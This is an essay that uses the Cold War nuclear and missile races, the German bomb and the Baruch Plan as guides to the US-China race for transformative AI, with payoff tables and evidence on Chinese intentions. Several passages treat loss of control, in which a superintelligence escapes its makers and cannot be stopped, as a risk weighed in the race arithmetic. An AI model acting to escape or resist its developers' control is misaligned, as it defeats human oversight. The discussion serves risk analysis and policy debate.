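# Cold War arms races as a guide to the race for transformative AI

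## The argument for racing and the Cold War examples behind it

In an arms race, each rival builds up its weapons in response to what it believes the others are doing. The standard example is the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. From 1945 to 1991 the two countries competed to build bombs and then the missiles to carry them, and they used much the same rocketry in their race to put people in space. Many officials, executives and scholars now describe the development of artificial intelligence as an arms race, with China in the Soviet Union's place. Those who want the United States to go faster cite the Cold War as a race worth winning, while those who want it to slow down cite the era's near-disasters and treaties.

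Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term describes AI's effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes its ability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, perhaps as far ahead of us, they suggest, as we are of frogs or fieldmice. A country could go through an AI-driven industrial revolution over several decades without anyone building a superintelligence, and a good deal of the argument for racing depends on whether people mean transformative AI or superintelligence.

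### The argument in four lines

Stripped of its rhetoric, the argument runs like this:

1. Transformative AI is coming.
2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all rivals, including their nuclear deterrents.
3. A hostile rival will build it if we do not.
4. Therefore we must be first.

Many experts expect transformative AI, but there is no proof that it is coming. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasts have since moved to earlier dates. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that many leaders of the top laboratories think superintelligence is possible within three to five years, but adds that it is "not a given". Sceptics also point out that even brilliant inventions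 have to get through procurement and production before they change an economy.

The argument for racing depends more on the claim about decisive advantage, which has less support. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays critics of racing still treat as the case to answer, wrote that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions that would have to hold for him to be right. First, military capability would have to jump, because if it grew gradually, other states could keep pace or intervene to stop the leader. Second, the new system would have to defeat the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence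 could do this against determined countermeasures.

Neither condition follows from the claim that transformative AI is coming. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state need not gain a decisive military edge. The argument for racing therefore depends on a much stronger claim, that superintelligence is coming and will arrive fast, which someone can reject while accepting that AI will transform the economy.

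An arms race may not require a hostile rival. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind, and both end up arming out of fear. The dilemma is worst when states can't tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones, and that seems especially hard to do with AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

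The argument for racing can hold even for leaders who seriously fear the technology. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build themselves. These leaders also see a 20% chance that China builds one if they hold back, and they regard every result of that, whether Chinese domination or a loss of control in China, as equally disastrous. They therefore build, because the risk is lower. Aschenbrenner adds that a comfortable lead improves safety because the leader can use part of it to get the system right. He thinks a treaty would be too unstable to rely on because the reward for breaking it would be so large.

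This is a strong argument, but the example depends on two assumptions. The first is that defeat by China would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe for all of humanity. The second is that the 20% is fixed, so nothing the United States did could change what China does. If mutual restraint could push that figure below 10%, the same arithmetic would favor holding back. Whether restraint could do this depends on how the two rivals respond to each other, which is the kind of problem game theory is designed to analyze.

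### Two games that look alike

The prisoner's dilemma is a product of the Cold War. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at RAND, the American policy research organisation (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet than if both betrayed each other.

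A philosophy teacher's 2026 forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives simple numbers for a nuclear version. Building the bomb lowers a state's payoff by 1. A state that alone has the bomb can take 2 from its rival. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 2 by holding back. So A builds whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each loses 1, when both could have gotten 0 by holding back.

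A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, differs only in that each side prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself. Katzke and Futerman give these payoffs, again with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now if B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still does better to race, getting 1 instead of 0. Each side wants to match the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to punish cheating because the temptation to cheat never goes away, whereas in a trust dilemma it mainly has to reveal cheating, so the main task is verification (checking that the other parties comply).

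Hunter Ash, an online commentator who rejects the safety case, argues that deterrence cannot work in the AI race as it does with nuclear weapons. A state can build a nuclear bomb without using it, but on the safety advocates' own view, building AGI is the same act as using it, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

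The forum essay answers Ash with a short calculation. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the harm if the winner loses control, and q the chance of that happening. Mutual restraint is worth 0, and building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD. Building alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint once q exceeds W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, far below Ash's figure. The formula leaves out the harm of losing the race because it assumes the rival is not racing. But the calculation does not resolve Ash's worry about a secret programme, since each side still has to know that the other has stopped.

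Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, two countries each choose a careful or a hasty pace, and both bear a shared risk if either is hasty. Suppose, for illustration, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that a careful country has a one in four chance of beating a hasty one. Two careful countries can then expect 6 each. A country that is hasty against a careful rival can expect 8, minus its expected loss from the shared risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that loss is less than 2, but mutual care becomes stable if it is more. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

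Which game the racers are in therefore depends largely on how dangerous they think the technology is. The RAND model assumes that both countries hold the same estimate, but real governments may not. If one government thinks the danger negligible and the other thinks it grave, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, does better to race as well. Cooperation in a trust dilemma therefore requires both governments to take the danger seriously. A government that expects very large gains and very little danger may even prefer a world where everyone races to one where everyone stops, in which case it faces no dilemma.

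### The nuclear rivalry, 1945–1991

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Its monopoly lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The United States exploded the first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed with a thermonuclear test in August 1953. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to war. The next year they set up a direct communications link and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defences and stop adding long-range missile launchers, though both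 kept adding warheads. They agreed to abolish their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons in July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, dates from the Second World War, and the rival its scientists feared was Germany. Writers on AI still routinely cite it alongside the Cold War cases, and in 2024 a US congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on it to acquire AGI.

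### Who is racing, and what they say about it

The American government says it is in a race. In July 2025 the White House released a strategy called "Winning the Race", which, Axios (2025) reported, allowed industry to move as fast as it wanted in the name of global competition. The government's page for *America's AI Action Plan* says that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan's introduction, which The Hill quoted, says the United States and its allies must win this race "like we won the space race".

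The stakes in that document are fairly ordinary, though. According to its introduction, the winner will gain influence over global standards, along with economic and military benefits, none of which requires superintelligence or the end of anyone's nuclear deterrent. By September 2026 President Trump was using language much closer to the four-line argument. On 13 September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). About a week later he wrote that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that he would only encourage it, or "SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)", according to Report's *Trump supports further development of AI* (2026). He had also told the reporters on 13 September that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". A leader who believes that puts the chance of losing control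 near zero, so on the calculations above he has no reason to hold back even if China does.

The racers are the United States, China and a handful of companies. Segal counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. He estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters and China had 15%. But he names three private firms, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as the largest sources of innovation. All three are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable models of their time. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024.

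During the Cold War, contractors built the missiles, but governments ordered and owned them. When the American and Soviet governments agreed in 1963 to test nuclear bombs only underground, nobody else in either country had any to test. An agreement on AI, by contrast, would have to bind firms that compete with each other as well as with China, and that understand the technology better than the officials regulating them.

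### Four tests of whether a race can be sustained

Whether a race can go on is a separate question from who is ahead. It has at least four parts: whether the racers can pay for the race, whether it avoids war, whether it leaves time for safety, and whether it ends in a state the racers would choose. This division is the report's own, and the writers cited here do not use it.

Participants in a race give up money and other things they value for as long as it lasts. The Cold War arms race ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union, although historians disagree about how much military spending contributed to the collapse.

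The test of war is whether the rivals can compete for years without fighting, even when one of them thinks it is about to lose for good. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but that record may make their rivalry look safer than it was. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a Soviet submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface with depth charges during the Cuban crisis. The captain and the political officer had both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

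The Cold War offers many lessons about haste and accidents, but it is only a partial guide to AI safety because nuclear warheads have no goals of their own. Katzke and Futerman point out that nuclear weapons need people to operate them, whereas a superintelligence could act by itself, and much of its military value would come from that autonomy.

The last test is the end state, the condition in which the race leaves everyone. The argument for being first depends on there being a finishing line after which the winner is safe. The United States seemed to cross that line in 1945, but four years later it had a nuclear-armed rival. In its simplest form, the argument for racing addresses only this test, by claiming that victory will be worth having. It takes for granted that the racers can afford the race, avoid a war, and keep the technology under their control.

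## Races against a rival who was not racing: the German bomb and the missile gap

The argument for racing assumes that a hostile rival will build the technology if we do not. Twice in the mid-twentieth century, American scientists and officials acted on that belief and were wrong. They feared a German atomic bomb that Germany had decided not to build, and then a huge Soviet missile force that turned out to be a handful of missiles. Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on catastrophic risks, compared the two cases in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay for people who work on AI. He drew mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, the nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers.

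### The German bomb, 1939–1945

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If each atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms, a small lump of material can release an enormous amount of energy. Szilárd saw that this might make a bomb and kept the idea secret for six years. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, which gave Germany a head start.

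On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilárd had largely drafted. The two men warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. They asked only for a contact in the government and help paying for experiments, although Belfield describes the letter as a call for a Manhattan Project. Very little happened for two years. In 1941 the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain, persuaded leading American scientists that a bomb was feasible and promised them British research. Roosevelt approved a full programme that October.

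Belfield gives three reasons why German leaders considered a bomb program of their own but rejected it in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war. Arms factories needed the materials and workers that the program would have used. Werner Heisenberg, the project's principal scientist, also could not guarantee that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. German physicists kept working on a small reactor, but nobody in Germany was building bomb factories.

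When Enrico Fermi's team produced the first chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, Germany had been out of the race for six months, but the Americans didn't know this. Most of their effort came afterwards. They built the large uranium and plutonium plants from 1943, and in its peak year the project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

In November 1944, American intelligence officers following the army across France captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and saw no sign of a bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team, had heard much the same from a British colleague that autumn. The threat of a German bomb had been his whole reason for being there, so he asked to leave. According to Ellsberg, he was the only scientist to resign for this reason, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling the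 others why he was leaving.

Rotblat wrote in 1985 about why the other scientists had stayed on the bomb project. The reason he heard most often was that they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but were afraid for their careers. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilárd and about seventy colleagues signed a petition to President Truman, who never saw it. The petition asked that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and said that they had built it as a defence against Germany.

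### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The missile scare began with a real Soviet achievement. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, then used the same kind of rocket to put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October and a dog into orbit a month later. America's long-range missile had failed a test in June, and in December the rocket for its first satellite attempt blew up on the launch pad.

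On 7 November 1957, four days after the Soviet Union launched a dog into orbit, the Gaither panel gave President Eisenhower a secret report warning that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. The United States then had almost no other way to strike the Soviet Union, so a surprise attack could have left it unable to retaliate. With that option, Soviet leaders could start a war, or threaten one and expect the Americans to give way.

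Ellsberg first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, when, as he remembered it, predictions of Soviet missile strength were at their highest. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959 if they made a crash effort, and thousands later in the 1960s. American analysts had already overestimated Soviet forces once. Belfield reports that from 1954 to 1957 the National Intelligence Estimates, which pool the views of the American intelligence agencies, credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers.

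| | What American analysts expected | What the Soviet Union had | What the United States had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Hundreds (estimates of 1954–57) | About 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and 93 ever built | More than 2,500 after the build-up |
| Intercontinental missiles | Several hundred by 1960–61 (estimates of 1958) | Four in 1961 | About 40 in 1961 |

American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By Ellsberg's account, analysts concluded the following year that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all unprotected at a single site, Plesetsk. The formal estimate of September 1961 was higher, at 10 to 25 launchers, but still far below several hundred.

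Several people had reasons to favor the high estimates. The Air Force, which wanted the missiles, believed in the gap. Analysts in the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, doubted it and were mostly ignored. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election, and Belfield says it is still unclear how much he believed in it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained, because boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" was an easy way to frighten the Americans. One reader asked Belfield whether arms manufacturers had fed RAND the inflated figures, and he replied that this was very much Ellsberg's view.

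The analysts were sincere. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer, and he and his colleague Alain Enthoven didn't join RAND's generous retirement plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. The analysts trusted the estimates partly because the estimates were secret. Outsiders who doubted the estimates could not see the evidence, and insiders felt they knew something the public did not. Secrecy also kept the mistake hidden after it was found, because the government classified the 1961 finding above Top Secret.

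The finding did not stop the build-up. By then missiles had factories, budgets and a place in the war plans, and the United States went on to deploy a thousand missiles of one type, the Minuteman. The Soviets began their own large build-up roughly five years after the Americans, and Belfield thinks fear of the gap plausibly brought the American missile force forward by about that much. This is a guess, because the United States would have wanted some missiles anyway and nobody can say how many Congress would have funded without the scare.

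One episode shows how the American lead affected Soviet decisions more clearly than the numbers do. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, gave a speech that let the Soviets know the Americans had seen through their bluff. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany four days earlier, and he took the speech as a deliberate humiliation in reply. Belfield counts the largest nuclear test ever, on 30 October, as part of the Soviet response, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke, so this can't be right as it stands. A link between the speech and the missiles in Cuba is easier to believe. Khrushchev had few missiles that could reach America from Soviet territory and plenty with a shorter range, so he had a good reason to move some of those closer.

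### Belfield's argument and his critics

Belfield worries that people who understand the dangers of AGI will make the same mistake. They would come to believe that a rival has a real chance, say more than 10%, of building it first, and would campaign for a sprint of their own. He has in mind a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings, costing about 0.4% of GDP a year (roughly $84 billion when he wrote). If the rival is not racing, the sprint would mainly make AGI arrive sooner, before anyone has worked out how to make it safe. He thought the most likely case was an American project prompted by fear of a Chinese one.

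Belfield concludes from the two stories that people should be highly confident a rival is sprinting before they back a sprint themselves, and should be wary when someone tells them that the proof is secret. He also wants scientists to remember how much power they have, since neither American programme could have gone ahead without them. He suggests that the physicists brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, because no government would easily have spent so much on it in peacetime. If it had arrived in the mid-1950s, Stalin would already have been dead, and the prospects for international control might have been much better. Belfield offers this last point as speculation, and it depends on a lot of things going right at once.

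In the comments, one reader pointed out to Belfield that two cases picked because they fit cannot show that people usually overrate their rivals. American analysts made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. Belfield conceded that he had not shown a pattern. Other examples support him, including the bomber gap and possibly the Western intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Another reader added that Japan supposedly started its biological weapons programme because Western writing about the need to ban such weapons convinced the Japanese that the West must have them. But nobody has counted the cases on both sides. Belfield said he meant the stories as a cautionary tale for machine learning researchers to remember when people talk about racing.

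A more serious complaint is that the scientists could not have known that Germany was not racing. A commenter who studies military AI accused Belfield of hindsight. He said that when a murderous regime might have been ahead, the right response to uncertainty was to weigh the possible outcomes, the worst of which was a Nazi monopoly on the bomb.

Let p be the chance that the rival is racing, L the harm of holding back if it is, and C the harm of racing if it is not. Racing is the better bet when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + L). If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been twenty times as bad as an unnecessary American bomb, racing made sense at any p above about 5%. In 1939, German scientists had just split the atom, so it would have been hard to put p lower than that.

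Belfield accepts this, calling the physicists arguably right given what they knew and the decisions made around 1957 to 1959 defensible too. He objects that neither programme stopped when p collapsed, in late 1944 for the bomb and in 1961 for the missiles. This criticism doesn't rely on hindsight, because people had the facts by then. If the only reason to build a weapon is that the enemy is building one, that reason disappears when the enemy gives up, yet only one man at Los Alamos left once it had. Those who stayed could correctly say that the war with Japan was still on, but Japan had no serious bomb programme either, so this was a different reason for finishing the bomb.

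Another reader thought it wasn't worth risking Nazi or Japanese dominance during a total war to get better arms control afterwards. Belfield answered that holding back was the normal choice at the time. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all saw that a bomb would take huge amounts of money, people and scarce materials and would probably come too late to matter. The United States was the exception, and it started its project only after two years of lobbying.

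One objection is that the Soviet programme was real, whatever Germany was doing, and Stalin might have had the bomb first if the Americans had held back. Belfield's essay partly answers this by arguing that the Soviet Union had no serious programme during the war, and caught up by 1949 only because its spies had taken so much from the Manhattan Project. On that account, the Americans did a good deal to create the rival who later seemed to justify the race. I doubt that this fully answers the objection, because Soviet physicists also understood fission and Stalin was unlikely to ignore it forever. If the Americans had held back in 1942, they might have faced the same choice ten years later.

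The formula gives a different result for AI because C is different. An unnecessary American bomb was bad for the world, but an unnecessary superintelligence could escape its makers' control, and many of the people who worry about that think it would be at least as bad as losing to China. If C is as large as L, racing makes sense only when p is above 50%. Anyone who takes loss of control seriously therefore needs much better evidence about China than the physicists needed about Germany. They also have to consider that racing might raise p by persuading China to start.

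### DeepSeek and the second Sputnik

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1, a language model that competed with the best American ones but needed only a small fraction of the computing power people had assumed necessary. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026) compare the two countries' reactions in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated R1 as having come out of nowhere to put China in the lead.

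The comparison with Sputnik is a good one, though it supports a different conclusion from Schumer's. Sputnik proved that Soviet rockets were powerful, but it gave no indication of how many missiles the Soviet Union had or planned to build, and the Americans guessed wrong. Similarly, R1 proved that a Chinese company could train a very good model cheaply, but it did not prove that the Chinese government has a programme to build superintelligence.

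Liu and Widder also describe how talk of a race can produce its own evidence. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened so that it could sell them in China under American export rules. A U.S. House committee then treated R1's success as a sign that the rules had gaps and needed tightening. Chinese state media concluded from the same chips that the blockade had failed and that China should rely on its own firms, so each government had a new reason to do what it already wanted to do.

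### The evidence that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, is the most prominent of those who say that only one side is racing to superintelligence. In his book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes a similar claim, that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

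Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors followed this up in April 2026 with a paper on how the technology industry has used the story. One of the co-authors set out much of its case in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The first piece of evidence comes from China's own plans. The AI+ Initiative, China's fullest statement of its AI strategy, aims to spread AI across industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology that is useful everywhere rather than a single finishing line.

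Other accounts of official thinking agree. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Chinese officials want AI that people use at every level of the economy and that the state can monitor and steer. The Communist Party's proposals for the Five-Year Plan listed the technologies it counts on for growth. As summarized in *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), by the state-run ECNS, the list includes quantum technology, fusion power, 6G and "embodied" AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), but not AGI.

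Private investment supports the same conclusion. Transformer reports that Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory, has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also has not pooled the country's AI chips, which it would need to do in a serious effort to build AGI the way Silicon Valley imagines it. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that simply adding computing power to language models will lead to AGI, and think that AGI will need a body.

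Some of those who warn about China's progress in AI stand to gain from the warnings. In 2017 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI invoked China in support of every proposal in its submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan, including looser copyright rules. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, opponents funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Their position resembles the Air Force's in 1958. These interests are a reason to check the evidence about China, but they don't show that the warnings are false. Transformer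 discloses that its own main funder also funded some of the think tanks that promoted limits on China's access to chips.

### The evidence that it is racing, or may start

The other side can point to what Chinese companies say they are doing. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, and that Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of its stock market listing on the same goal. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.AI), told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for research into how such systems reach their decisions, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. Many people expect self-improvement to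 turn AGI into superintelligence, so Zhipu's plan goes well beyond putting chatbots in factories.

According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, by late November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and the chief AI scientist of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

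The Chinese government also has ambitions, though not the ones Americans usually attribute to it. Mint reports that in September 2026 a senior Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". A security dilemma is already at work. When the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, Chinese officials reacted with alarm and pushed their own companies to match it. Z.AI said in August that it had done so.

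Economists estimate that Chinese state-guided funds also put more than $184 billion into the country's AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in 2025 the government and state banks committed hundreds of billions more, according to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* (2026), a Greek summary of New York Times reporting. Private investors in the United States put in $285 billion in 2025 alone, more than three times what Belfield had counted as a national sprint. The Chinese total is large enough to pay for a serious attempt at AGI. But according to Enikos, China's leaders want applications first, because the population is ageing and factories and hospitals will be short of workers. The published totals do not separate spending on AGI from spending on applications.

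Chip purchases are just as hard to interpret. At a debate covered by IT Brief, an American think-tank director quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation, which is not a neutral source, describes a 2026 American prosecution of people accused of ordering about 750 servers containing nearly $170 million worth of restricted chips and routing them through Thailand to hide that they were bound for China. Someone in China clearly wants those chips badly, but a company that runs a popular chatbot would want them too, and $170 million is very little compared with what American companies spend on data centres.

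Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026) that Americans keep mistaking China's ambitions for its achievements. Chinese models still trail American ones, and China's biggest constraint is its shortage of advanced chips and memory. Without the chips, China cannot turn its extra electricity into much computing. Some scientists have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

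Chinese officials seem to take the idea of superintelligence more seriously than they used to. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though the article did not advocate slowing down. Leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion have a reason to want a treaty but also, for the first time, a reason to want to build superintelligence first, and it is difficult to know which will matter more to them.

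### How to tell

The evidence is limited, but I think that the Chinese government was not racing to superintelligence in late 2026, that some Chinese companies had begun trying to build AGI and self-improving systems, and that the state would probably back them if it came to think the prize was real.

China's lack of a state programme is weaker evidence that it is not racing than Ó hÉigeartaigh's side sometimes suggests. A country can drift into a race through its companies without its leaders deciding to enter one. The United States has not pooled its chips either, and it leaves AGI to private companies, yet its officials say openly that they are in a race. It has also loosened its export rules to let Nvidia sell China a more capable chip, the H200, under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it is not racing consistently.

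China's low spending and modest plans also don't show what it would do if it could do more. A government that doesn't want superintelligence would look much the same today as one that can't get the chips for it. Ellsberg faced the same problem in 1961. He reasoned that the Soviets could not be planning to conquer the world, because they could have built many more missiles in the three years since their first test and hadn't. He was right that they had passed up the chance of a first strike. But their early missiles were also clumsy weapons, and when they had better ones later in the 1960s, they built hundreds of them.

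China's use of AI chips once they are no longer scarce, whether because of H200 sales or production in its own factories, will be evidence of whether it is racing. If the chips are used mainly to run AI for hospitals, factories and government offices, the people who call the race a fiction will have been right about the state's intentions. If officials instead pool chips from several companies for a few very large training projects aimed at self-improving AI, those people will have been wrong, or right only about an earlier period.

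Belfield suggests watching other signs, such as where governments spend their money and whether leading researchers stop publishing. The second would be especially informative in China, where companies have let anyone download many of their best models. A government would not let companies give away a weapon it expected to win a decisive strategic advantage, so if the Chinese government ordered them to stop and their top scientists disappeared from public view, that would be strong evidence of a change. All this will be harder than counting missiles at Plesetsk, because a satellite photograph of a data centre will not show whether the machines inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

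## The American nuclear monopoly and the failed plan for international control, 1945–1949

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It had won a race for what looked like a decisive weapon, and these four years are the best evidence available about how much such a win benefits the winner. American leaders tried, without much conviction, to trade the monopoly for a system that would stop every country, including their own, from building bombs. They could also have threatened or attacked the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, but they never seriously tried to.

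### The plan to own the uranium

Even before the atomic bomb was built, some scientists wanted a bargain with the Soviet Union. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project and start talks on controlling it. Churchill thought this brought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes". That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior scientists, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace what became of these ideas because they think the episode may hold lessons for governing AI.

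In December 1945 Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission. The State Department needed a proposal for the commission, so a committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the board, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the other members the physics and did most of the drafting. Their proposal is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

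Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) argued in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that inspection alone would not work. Uranium and the plants that process it can serve a power station or a bomb, so an inspector who finds such a plant can't tell what its owner intends. They therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own every uranium mine and every plant that could make bomb material. Finding anyone else running such a mine or plant would be enough to prove a violation.

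Countries could still do research and run power stations, using fuel the Authority supplied. The Authority would spread its own plants around the world in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a large advantage. Oppenheimer also hoped to "denature" the fuel by mixing in another form of the same element to make it unusable in bombs. Other scientists attacked this idea as soon as the report became public, and it has never worked well enough to rely on.

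According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, the consultants left out any penalties for cheating because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

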